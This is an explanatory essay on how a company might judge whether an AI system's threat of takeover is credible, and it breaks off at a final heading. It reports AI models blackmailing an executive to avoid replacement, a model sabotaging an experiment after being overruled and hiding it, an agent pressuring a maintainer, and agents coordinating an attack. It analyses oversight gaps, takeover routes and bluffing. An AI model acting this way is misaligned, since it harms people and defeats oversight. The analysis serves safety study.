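# Verifying whether an AI system's threat of takeover is credible

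## When an AI bargains from the power it says it has

An AI takeover occurs when an AI system, or several acting together, gains lasting control over decisions that humans can no longer reverse. None has happened. People who worry about one mostly worry about misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The worry has become more practical as companies use large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text) as agents that read email, write code and run experiments with little supervision.

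An AI might ask the people who run it for something and say or imply that it could otherwise seize control, whereas the AI in the usual takeover story keeps its plans secret. Those people would then have to work out whether the power is real. They might make concessions to an AI that doesn't have it or dismiss one that does. No publicly known AI system has made a takeover threat that anyone judged credible, so the evidence on how to judge such threats comes from bargaining theory, from tests and incidents involving AI systems up to late 2026, and from threats that humans have made to one another.

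### Threats, warnings and bluffs

A takeover threat is a statement or hint by an AI that it will seize control, or try to, unless it gets something. A warning predicts an event that the speaker's own choice won't cause. An AI that tells its developer "the next model you train will break out of your controls" is giving a warning. The developer may well want to act on it, but giving the AI something in return would not affect the next model.

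Warnings and threats are harder to tell apart when an AI makes predictions about itself. "Systems in my position resist when people turn them down" sounds like a warning, but the speaker would be the one resisting, and it could decide not to. A useful check is whether the speaker would behave differently once it had what it wanted. If so, the statement works as a threat, even if it is phrased as a prediction.

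An AI's power can also affect decisions without anyone mentioning it. A company that knows one model runs most of its servers may grant that model's requests out of caution, even though the model has never mentioned its control over them. The company then has no claim to check, only its own estimate of what the model could do.

A threat is credible if its maker could carry it out and would choose to if the other side refused. This is stricter than the everyday sense, in which a credible threat is one that people believe. The stricter sense is more useful because people sometimes believe empty threats and dismiss real ones. A bluff is a threat whose maker knows that it could not or would not carry it out. A mistaken threat is one whose maker wrongly believes that it could carry it out. An AI that has never tried anything similar might easily make this mistake. A perfect lie detector would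 expose a bluff but not a mistaken threat, because an AI making a mistaken threat is sincere.

### Why anyone would bargain with an AI

A developer that suspects its model is misaligned can try to train the problem away or contain the model with monitoring and restrictions, but both can fail. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a 2026 overview, presents deals as a further defence, in which the developer offers a misaligned AI money or computing power in exchange for honest work or evidence of its own misconduct. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues there that an agent that can't get what it wants by cooperating can only pursue it in uncooperative ways. An AI that could try to take power, but was far from sure of succeeding, might prefer a decent offer.

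The obvious objections to deals with AIs are that nobody knows whether current models want anything in a sense that payment could satisfy, or whether a deal made in one conversation would bind the same model in the next. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, says that the AIs need only act as if they can make deals, whatever goes on inside them. There is little direct evidence. In one experiment that Transformer describes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, in some versions with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time. The money had no more effect on its behaviour than the chance to take its objections to Fish.

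*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) works out a specific version of the idea. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and acts strategically to further them. The paper imagines a model in 2028 that would love to dominate the future but knows that it is too weak. It does its job most of the time but sabotages safety research where this is hard to notice. Later that year its developer deploys a more capable successor, which eventually leads to a takeover. According to the paper, a deal with the earlier model could have prevented this. The developer would pay into a foundation that represents the AI's interests, with most of the money held in escrow until people can establish whether the AI kept its side. In return, the AI would, among other things, demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report the security holes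 it knew about.

The proposal covers only "early" AIs, which have at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. That figure includes control won through a successor that the AI had managed to shape to its own ends. (The authors also count a substantial share of total power as "taking over", a looser standard than control that humans can no longer reverse.)

The limit comes from the AI's outside option, which is what it can expect to get without a deal. For a misaligned AI this may include attempting a takeover, and a rational AI will reject any offer worth less to it than its outside option. Redwood Research expects a powerful AI that keeps valuing extra resources, however many it already has, to ignore modest offers. A tempting offer to such an AI might have to include a substantial fraction of control over the future. Early AIs would accept less, because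 they would probably fail if they attempted a takeover and should expect to be replaced soon by more capable models that may not share their goals.

### A request for computing power

Suppose a company's most capable model asks for a guaranteed share of the company's computing power and says that it could take control if the company refuses. The company does not know whether the model is a strong type, with a substantial chance of taking over if it tried, or a weak type, with almost none. The model has also claimed only that it is able to take control, without explicitly saying that it would try, so the company has to infer its intention.

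How much a company has to offer the model depends heavily on whether the model is the strong or the weak type. As an invented example, suppose full control is worth 100 to the model and a failed attempt is worth nothing, setting aside what the model would have if it simply carried on working. An attempt is then worth 30 to a strong type with a 30% chance of success and 1 to a weak type with a 1% chance, and a deal has to be worth more than that. If the model thinks there is only an even chance that the company will keep its word, the promise has to be worth more than 60 to the strong type and more than 2 to the weak type.

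The size of the offer needed also depends on the AI's preferences. Suppose a tenth of all resources would be worth 90 to the model because it has little use for the rest. Even the strong type would then do better to accept a guaranteed tenth than to gamble on everything. This is why Redwood Research thinks deals with such easily satisfied AIs might work even after they have gained a substantial chance of takeover.

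Whatever its preferences, a weak AI that passes for a strong one can demand far more, thirty times as much in the first set of numbers. It may be able to pass because it knows its real chances of taking over and humans cannot observe them. Redwood Research takes this point about private information from James Fearon's 1995 analysis of why rational states go to war, and applies it to both parties, since humans and AIs each have reason to misrepresent their strength to get better terms. However, an AI that hopes to attack later would rather look harmless, and one that expects humans to use whatever they learn against it may prefer to disclose nothing.

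The model in the example is also offering restraint, which is much harder to check than what Redwood Research proposes to buy, such as a report of a security hole that engineers can verify. A model that could take over today could still do so next month, when it would also have a guaranteed share of the computing power.

### The blackmail experiment of 2025

The closest behaviour researchers have produced in experiments is blackmail. In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without human approval. In the main version, its instructions were to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive called Kyle Johnson planned to wipe Alex that day and install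 a replacement with opposite aims, and that Kyle was having an affair. To rule out gentler options, the researchers included emails implying that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, and that the people who could overrule him were out of reach.

Anthropic ran each model 100 times. Among the five models in its main figure, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Rates varied more across the full set of 16 models. GPT-4o resorted to blackmail in 15% of runs, and Llama 4 Maverick in none until a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. Some models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement even though they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared the company's priorities. Opus 4 still did so in 86% of those runs, while GPT-4.1's rate fell to about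 zero. When there was neither a threat to the model nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

Some of the messages were explicit threats, such as one telling Kyle that his wife, a colleague and the board would receive documentation of the affair unless he cancelled the 5 p.m. wipe. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle about personal considerations that deserved careful thought and gave him seven minutes. It noted in its written reasoning that this implied knowledge of the affair without an explicit threat. In another run, the same model wrote to Kyle's wife instead of bargaining with him, hoping that the crisis would distract him.

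The percentages are hard to interpret. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, cautions that the results do not imply that 96% of AI email managers would blackmail their bosses. Many would have tried persuasion first if the emails had left that option open. He still finds the result troubling because companies routinely replace old models.

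The models may also have suspected a test. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real, the model called it an evaluation in 64.8% of 500 runs and real in 21.4%. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of the runs it called an evaluation and 55.1% of those it called real. This suggests the tests might understate the problem, although a model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour. The data company Scale ran similar tests and got notably different results. Scale's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* reports that Opus 4 recognised the early versions as tests without any prompting, and stopped mentioning that it might be in a test only after several rounds of changes to disguise them.

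The successors to these models do much better on this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on it. In the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the earlier behaviour largely to gaps in safety training, which was then almost entirely chat and included very little tool use. According to them, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to.

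Kutasov and colleagues say that a zero is "not a guarantee" of safety elsewhere. Anthropic had trained two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios built much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Evidence on other developers' newer models is weaker. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a rerun of the blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario on four small or fast models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. None took the harmful action in 48 runs, though some of the blackmail runs hit their length limit before the model had finished. According to the paper, a real test would need harder, less public scenarios.

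Other kinds of misconduct have not gone away. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in 14 newer models from six developers. In one simulation, the model had objected to an experiment at an AI company and its superiors had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. In the transcript the paper examines most closely, the model made no threat and reasoned that open resistance would fail because the team would restart the job.

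At least one case has occurred outside the laboratory. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the programming library matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026). Lynch and colleagues read the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The agent published the attack before making any demand that depended on it, so this too was pressure without a threat in the strict sense.

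In the blackmail scenario, unlike in a takeover threat, nobody could doubt the model's power. Alex had the emails and could send one in a moment. Kyle knew about the affair, so a message that mentioned it was enough to prove that the model held the secret. He had reason to doubt only whether the model would go through with it, since exposing him would not in itself stop the wipe. The company that receives the request for computing power has no such proof, because the model's message refers to nothing that the company can recognise as something the model already has. A takeover would take many steps, against people trying to stop it, and the company would have to judge the model's chances of completing them all.

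## What has to be true for a takeover threat to be real

A takeover threat is real only if the model has the necessary skills, is in a position to use them, can get past the people trying to stop it, and would go ahead if the request for computing power were refused. The company that received the request should assess each condition separately, because the evidence comes from different places. Tests provide some evidence of the model's skills, and the company's access records help show whether it is in a position to use them, but neither helps much in judging whether it would go ahead.

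### Skills, position and defences

A model's skills are what it could do given the opportunity, such as finding security holes, persuading people or carrying out a plan that takes weeks. Its position is what it already holds or can reach, including passwords, money, equipment it can operate, copies of itself on machines the company doesn't control, and people or other AI systems that would help it. Two copies of the same model have the same skills, but if one runs in a sealed test environment and the other administers the company's servers, only the second can do much with those skills.

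Physical means are the part of position that a language model most obviously lacks. It cannot guard a building or repair a power line, although it might pay or persuade people to do these things. Robots could eventually provide those means. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, treats the convergence of robotics and advanced AI as something to prepare for.

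Defences are the measures people have in place, inside the company and in the wider world, to notice and stop a takeover attempt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the seventh essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes an AI's options as the product of its capabilities and its environment. The same model is therefore more dangerous at a company with worse security.

Carlsmith also points out two ways oversight can fail even when the overseers would recognise bad behaviour if they saw it. They may be able to check only some of the AI's actions. If a company checks one action in ten at random and the AI needs only three actions, there is a 73% chance that the company checks none of them. Or the checks may come too late, because the AI does everything it needs to do in a short period.

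The company also has to assess what the model could reach from its current position, because a model that is good at breaking into computers can gain access it doesn't have today.

### Whether the AI would go ahead

Carlsmith's second essay examines when an AI would be willing to "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its developers did not intend. The essay's first preconditions are that the AI makes plans, acts on them, and sticks to them long enough to carry them out, and that the plans it considers include one for going rogue. The AI also has to care about what happens in the world, over a long enough period to win power and then use it. A model that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Likewise, a model whose concerns end with the current conversation could write a takeover threat but would have no reason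 to spend months carrying it out.

If the preconditions hold, the AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best cooperative one. Carlsmith's example is an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with stealing about $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, given that she would have to spend it on the run ("ambition"), how much she minds lying and stealing ("inhibition"), how much she fears being caught ("failure aversion"), and how content she is with her job ("satisfaction").

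Carlsmith doesn't turn this into a formula, but the invented numbers from the request for computing power show how the comparison works. Full control was worth 100 to the model, and the strong type had a 30% chance of getting it. Suppose now that failure is worth −10, because the company would retrain or delete the model, and that the model dislikes the deception involved enough to knock another 5 off the value of trying. The attempt is then worth

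0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−10) − 5 = 18.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of winning, and carrying on with its job after a refusal is worth 15 to it. If the attempt is worth more than 15, the model would rather make it, and the threat is credible. But if failure is worth −20, the attempt is worth only 11, even though the chance of winning is the same. The model would then go back to work, and if it knows this about itself, the threat was a bluff.

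Small changes to the model's options can therefore matter even when takeover remains possible. In the first version, if better security cut the chance of success from 30% to 25%, the value of the attempt would fall to 12.5, which is less than the value of the job.

The value of the job has to be what the model expects it to be worth after the company refuses. A company that has just received a takeover threat may decide to retrain the model whatever happens next. If the model expects that, carrying on may be worth nothing to it, so even an attempt worth 11 would be better. But the company will also be watching more closely, so the attempt may have less than a 30% chance of success.

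All this is much simpler for an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. As Carlsmith explains, such an AI has little reason to worry about failure, and it can probably find a route that it doesn't mind taking. Even a mild preference for being in control might then be enough to motivate it. Much of the classic writing about AI takeover is about this sort of AI, which may be why it often moves so quickly from "could" to "would". For an AI with a 30% chance of success, the company needs separate evidence that it could take over and that it would try.

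### A chain of steps

Suppose that to take over, the model would have to get a copy of itself beyond the company's reach, stay hidden, gather money and computing power, defeat efforts to stop it, and keep control permanently. If each step has a 70% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, even though the model would probably succeed at any one of them.

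This is a good reason not to infer from one impressive feat that an AI could take over, but several of its assumptions are too doubtful for it to give a reliable probability.

The most doubtful assumption is that the steps are independent. Whatever makes a model good at staying hidden probably also helps it defeat its opponents. Suppose the company thinks the model is equally likely to be a strong type, which succeeds at each step 95% of the time, or a weak type, which succeeds 45% of the time. Each step still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance of completing all five is now about 40%, since the strong type gets through 77% of the time and the weak type only 2%. Success at one step also becomes evidence that the model will succeed at the others. If the company learns that the model has managed the first step, it should raise its estimate for the second from 70% to 79%.

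Steps can also be related in a way that makes takeover less likely, because success at an early stage may alert people. If the first three steps keep their 70% chances but the alarm cuts the last two to 30% each, the overall chance of takeover falls to 3%.

The calculation also assumes that the AI has only one way to do each step. If it has a second, independent method for every step, also with a 70% chance of working, it fails at a step only when both methods fail. Each step then has a 91% chance of success, and the whole chain has a 62% chance. Repeated attempts also raise the odds. Five independent tries, each with a 17% chance of success, give a 60% chance that at least one works. But the AI doesn't get the other four tries if the company catches it and shuts it down after the first, so the number of tries depends on whether failures are visible and whether the AI survives them.

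An analyst can also make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into more steps. Ten steps with a 70% chance of success each give the whole plan less than a 3% chance. But when someone splits a step in two, each part should be more likely to succeed than the original step, and people who make these lists tend to forget to raise the probabilities.

Nobody has measured the 70%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, so insiders share personal estimates. An estimate for one step of a takeover is somewhat easier to debate, but it is still mostly judgement.

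Even if the steps aren't independent, a plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely unavoidable step. If every route to takeover requires a step that the model has a 5% chance of completing, an attempt has at most a 5% chance of success. The company might do better to look for such a step than to estimate the probabilities of all five steps. But it is hard to show that a step is unavoidable, because a clever enough AI might find a way around it that no human has thought of.

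### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They asked only whether an attempt could succeed, leaving aside whether an AI would make one.

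The team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. Extinction from disease was harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to deal with communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

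The full report is more cautious than Vermeer's summary that extinction would be "very hard" to bring about. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could neither establish that the disease scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. The team called greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it was unclear what AI would contribute. It also acknowledged that an attacker could combine methods, which again raises the problem of several routes.

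The team identified four requirements from the scenarios. The AI would have to have human extinction as its objective, control the physical systems involved (such as chemical plants), persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain it were gone. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing.

This is the right sort of list for the company to make, but it would have to change the entries, because taking control is a different task from killing everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that those who seize power by force usually do it by showing strength and disabling resistance. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The Observatory also argues that an AI that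 had seized power could take as long as it liked over anything else.

In that case RAND's fourth requirement mostly no longer applies, since an AI that controls people can have them keep the power stations running. But the Rotterdam comparison makes the attacker's task look easier than it was. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and that nobody doubted could bomb another city, and the 1,150 deaths don't measure what it took to get that army there. Unlike extinction, taking control would also require the AI to keep controlling living people, who might organise against it.

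The Observatory makes a better objection to the method, which is that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should stick to the three kinds of attack its researchers examined. A commenter on the reply answered that the Observatory had offered no concrete alternative. Both complaints seem fair. Finding that the known routes are hard is evidence only about those routes, and the suggestion that an AI might think of something else gives the company nothing to check.

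### Harm short of takeover

RAND's standard was so strict that a nuclear war started by an AI would not have met it. The company could make a similar mistake by considering only whether the model could take over the world. Even if its engineers show convincingly that it could not, the model might still be able to destroy a year of research, publish customers' data or shut down a hospital that relies on it. Refusing the model's demands could then lead to serious harm, even though its threat of takeover was empty.

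A takeover attempt could do this kind of damage before it fails. In the chain of five independent steps, 83% of attempts fail, but almost a third of all attempts complete at least two steps before failing. After those two steps, the model has a copy of itself outside the company and has stayed hidden for a while. People may eventually regain control and still have a lot to repair.

An extortionist with limited power can be dangerous. In August 1980, men pretending to deliver a copying machine left a large box at Harvey's, a casino hotel near Lake Tahoe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) recounts that a message left with the box demanded $3 million and warned that any attempt to disarm the bomb would set it off. The extortionist offered to reveal a combination of switches that would make it safe to move. The bomb was real and contained 1,000 pounds of dynamite, according to Cameron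 Reed, who has written a history of the US nuclear emergency team for the American Physical Society. It exploded when the authorities tried to disarm it, but nobody was hurt.

The company should therefore estimate the two dangers separately. Suppose that the model, if it tried, would have a 1% chance of taking over and a 60% chance of wiping out research worth $50 million. If it is certain to try, the expected loss from the second danger is $30 million. That might justify a concession of some size, or better backups, which would probably be cheaper. It would not justify handing over anything that makes a takeover much more likely, as a guaranteed share of the company's computing power might.

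Willingness to carry out sabotage also has to be assessed separately. A model that destroys research after being refused computing power doesn't get the computing power by doing so, but it might do it anyway to make its next threat more believable or because the damage helps it escape. Willingness to risk a takeover attempt doesn't imply willingness to commit sabotage for its own sake, or vice versa.

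### Finding out what the AI already has

Position is the part of credibility that the company can best investigate by searching for evidence. Copies of the model, passwords, payments and messages to accomplices all exist somewhere, and most of them leave records. But the search can take a long time, as several incidents in 2026 showed, although none of them involved a threat.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI did not link them to the attack until 20 July, and even then it could say only that they had *likely* carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

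On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organisations published reports that gave a fuller picture. One of these organisations was METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and their main motive seems to have been to understand how it was scored. OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and the public did not learn how many had cooperated until more than six weeks after the attack. Anyone assessing that system's position in mid-July would have badly undercounted the agents working with it.

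Other incidents took longer to discover. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. An incident involving a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August.

Anthropic had a similar problem. According to the Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anthropic may have discovered the breaches some time before it disclosed them. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

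If the company searches for a week and finds nothing, it hasn't learned very much. Suppose it starts by thinking that there is an even chance the model has a hidden copy, and that a week's search would find the copy 20% of the time if there is one. Finding nothing should lower its estimate only from 50% to 44%. If two months of searching would find a copy 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to 9%, but the model's deadline may well fall before the two months are up.

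A company that has received a threat would search harder than OpenAI or Anthropic had reason to at first, which should shorten the delay. But a model preparing a takeover would have more reason to hide than agents curious about a scoring system. Theft of a model is also harder to notice than theft of uranium, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

### How the United States assesses nuclear threats

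The US government has had decades of practice with extortionists who claim to have enormous destructive power. In 1970 the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a note on his windscreen claiming that a nuclear bomb was hidden in the city. A second note included a drawing of the bomb, which an expert judged roughly accurate. The police traced the notes to a 14-year-old boy through a return address and his handwriting. Reed, who tells the story, says the government had no procedure for such cases at the time.

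In May 1974 the FBI received a letter demanding $200,000 and threatening to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston. *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) recounts how the rushed response led to a permanent search team, NEST, staffed from the national laboratories. Sending NEST out for every letter would have been expensive. In 1977 the government funded a project to judge which messages were credible enough to justify a search, according to The Black Vault's *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages, October 1985*. The project brought together nuclear weapons laboratories, RAND and the Syracuse Research Corporation. The resulting programme moved to the Department of Homeland Security in 2003 and also assesses some chemical and biological threats, according to Buckley's *Nuclear and Radiological Threats*.

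The assessors ask whether a threat is technically feasible and operationally practical, and whether the sender has the resolve to carry it out. Two teams work on every case to check each other's conclusions.

Almost all the nuclear threats have been hoaxes. Reed counts some 350 since 1970, and Richelson says that only about a dozen of the more than 100 threats and incidents from 1974 to 1996 led to a deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit* had earlier put the number of responses at 20 out of some 70 cases, so people evidently count these differently. The clearest exception came in 1979, when an employee of a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, stole about 150 pounds of uranium. It was too weakly enriched for a bomb, but he made a threat he could carry out with it, which was to send samples to newspapers and activists unless he was paid.

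The number of nuclear hoaxes is weak evidence that an AI system's takeover threat is empty. Anyone with a typewriter could send a nuclear threat, but hardly anyone could get a bomb. The boy in Orlando had no uranium, whereas the model asking for computing power may already have passwords to the servers because the company gave them to it. There is also no record of earlier takeover threats to show how many are empty.

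The three questions apply to an AI's threat better than the statistics do. To judge technical feasibility, the company would ask whether a system with the model's skills could take over from any realistic starting point. The model's message doesn't describe how it would do so. Even if it did, a plausible description would prove little, as the drawing in Orlando showed. A 14-year-old made that drawing, and a language model, which has read far more, could more easily produce a plausible description.

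Operational practicality is whether this particular model, on its current servers, could carry out a takeover against the defences that exist now. It covers both position and defences, and the company has most to gain from investigating it. If the engineers find that the model can't send anything outside the building without a person's approval, and that the approval system has never failed, a skilled model might still be a weak type. If they find instead that the model has run most of the company's security software for a year, they should doubt their own records, since the model may have been able to alter them.

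The rule about two teams is useful for the same reason. At an AI company, both teams might well use the model itself, or other copies of it, to help go through millions of log entries, and then they wouldn't really be checking each other. Carlsmith classes such help as "untrusted" because the copies might be working with the model under investigation.

Building the whole procedure around a message is also risky. In a critique of one nuclear exercise, published by the National Security Archive, the reviewer complained that the teams from Los Alamos were "off base". They had expected the usual letter with demands and had not grasped that they were assessing intelligence reports about an attack at an early stage. An AI company would make the same mistake on a larger scale if it waited for a threat before asking what its model could do.

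Resolve is the hardest of the three to assess. The nuclear programme had a psycholinguist, Murray Miron, study the wording of letters for clues about who wrote them. Even with a human threatener, though, the assessment is partly subjective, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says of nuclear threats between states. The model in the example has said only that it *could* take control. To judge whether it would, the company has to fill in Carlsmith's comparison. It doesn't know how much the model wants control, how badly the model wants to avoid failing, or what the model expects to happen after a refusal, so the obvious step is to ask it.

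## Why the AI's word cannot settle the matter

Suppose the company asks the AI how likely it would be to win and whether it would carry out its threat. The AI will get more out of the company if it seems strong and determined, so it has a reason to give the same answers whether or not they are true. Governments have the same problem with each other, and political scientists usually analyze it with the bargaining model of war. The model shows when two sides should be able to reach a deal instead of fighting, how much each could gain by exaggerating its strength, and why talking often doesn't help.

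### Why a deal should be possible

Wars destroy things that both sides want, and both sides know this beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they don't agree on something close to the likely result instead of fighting. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

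*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the idea to humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Both sides want the same stake, which might be money, computing power or influence over the future, and which is worth 1. If they fight, the conflict destroys a fraction d of the stake and the winner takes the rest. The AI wins with probability p.

The AI can expect p(1 − d) from a conflict, so it will accept any share larger than that. Humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so they will give up any share smaller than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Subtracting the AI's minimum from the humans' maximum gives

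1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) − p(1 − d) = d.

The range of deals that both sides would accept is exactly as large as the loss that a deal would avoid. If a conflict would destroy a fifth of the stake, an AI with a 60% chance of winning will accept any share above 48% of the stake, and humans will concede up to 68%. An AI with a 5% chance will accept any share above 4%, and humans will concede up to 24%. A deal is possible in both cases, but its terms depend heavily on the AI's chance of winning.

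Fearon lists three assumptions behind this result. Both sides must recognise that there is some true probability of winning, even if neither knows what it is. Neither side can prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff. The stake must also be divisible.

An AI might well violate the second assumption, because nobody knows what preferences it would have. If it had a 60% chance of winning but no use for less than 70% of the stake, humans would keep at most 30% in a deal and could expect 32% from fighting, so no deal would suit both sides. On the third assumption, computing power is easy to divide, but a switch that lets people turn the AI off is harder to divide, and Goldstein points out that any agreement about such a switch also changes who would win a later conflict.

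### When the two sides disagree about the odds

The calculation so far used one value of p for both sides. If the AI puts its chance of winning at p_A and humans put it at p_H, the AI will demand at least p_A(1 − d), while humans will offer at most d + p_H(1 − d). No deal exists when

(p_A − p_H)(1 − d) > d.

Suppose fighting would destroy 20% of what is at stake (d = 0.2). An AI that believes it has a 60% chance of winning will accept no less than 48% of the total. Humans who believe its chance is 5% will offer no more than 24%. The two sides will fight, even though both would have been better off with a deal based on the true odds, whatever those are.

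At this level of destruction, a disagreement of more than 25 percentage points rules out a deal. If a conflict would destroy only a twentieth of the stake, a disagreement of about 5 points is enough, and if it would destroy half, no disagreement would be large enough to prevent a deal. A quiet takeover is therefore more worrying than a ruinous one in at least one respect. If an AI could take control of the company's servers without breaking anything, even a small disagreement about its chances would rule out a deal.

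For the disagreement to prevent a deal, the humans must also think the AI is weaker than it believes itself to be. If they think it is stronger, they can always reach a deal with it, though they may concede far too much.

Fearon argues that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. Each should also realise that its own estimate is missing the other's information. Both would gain by sharing what they know, and the puzzle is why they don't.

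The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows why one side may be unable to convince the other of its strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and its leaders knew how far their own army had improved. They were willing to compromise, but they had no good way to tell the Russians what they knew. The Russians had no reason to believe a bare claim about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

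An AI that knows of a hole in the company's security is in a similar position, because engineers could close the hole as soon as they heard about it. *Agenda*, a proposal for research on trade with partly misaligned AIs, notes that the developers may also need to reveal their security measures during negotiations, and that either side could then end the talks and keep what it had learned.

Goldstein also suggests that AIs and humans may analyse data so differently that they reach different conclusions from the same facts. They might then still disagree even after a complete and honest exchange of information.

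### Why the claim carries no information

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. If the company offered 0.48 to an AI that said it was strong and 0.04 to one that said it was weak, a weak AI would get twelve times as much by lying, so both types would say they were strong. If the company had thought there was a 10% chance that its AI was strong, it should still think so after hearing the claim, because a weak AI would have said the same thing.

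Fearon proves a more general version. If the speaker loses nothing by making an announcement, and the listener doesn't choose its demands at random, the listener will make the same demand whatever the speaker says. So the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken.

An honest speaker also has trouble being believed when a bluffer would say the same thing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders expected Russia to say something like that whether or not it was serious. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

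The AI can't make its threat credible by wording it better, since a weak AI could use the same words. Making both sides smarter may not help either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that general advances in AI may not solve these failures, because they come from the parties' incentives. An AI's claim to be weak is no better as evidence, since an AI planning an attack would also make it.

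Developers try to train AIs to be honest, and an honest AI wouldn't bluff. If half of weak AIs would refuse to claim strength they lacked, and every other AI would claim to be strong, hearing the claim should raise the company's estimate of the chance that the AI is strong from 10% to about 18%. But an AI that threatens its developer has already departed from its training in one way, and the company can't easily tell whether it is still honest. Even an honest AI can be wrong about its chances of success.

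Fearon notes that talk can matter more between parties who expect to deal with each other many times, because each has a reputation to protect. But an AI that expects the company to retrain or replace it within months has little reason to protect its reputation. The AI's word is more useful on subjects where it would gain nothing by lying. For example, an AI that would rather have computing power than money has good reason to say so, and the company can probably believe it.

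All of this concerns the content of what the AI says. Speaking up at all may have put the AI at a disadvantage, and the fact that it did so is separate evidence.

### Paying every AI or gambling on a weak one

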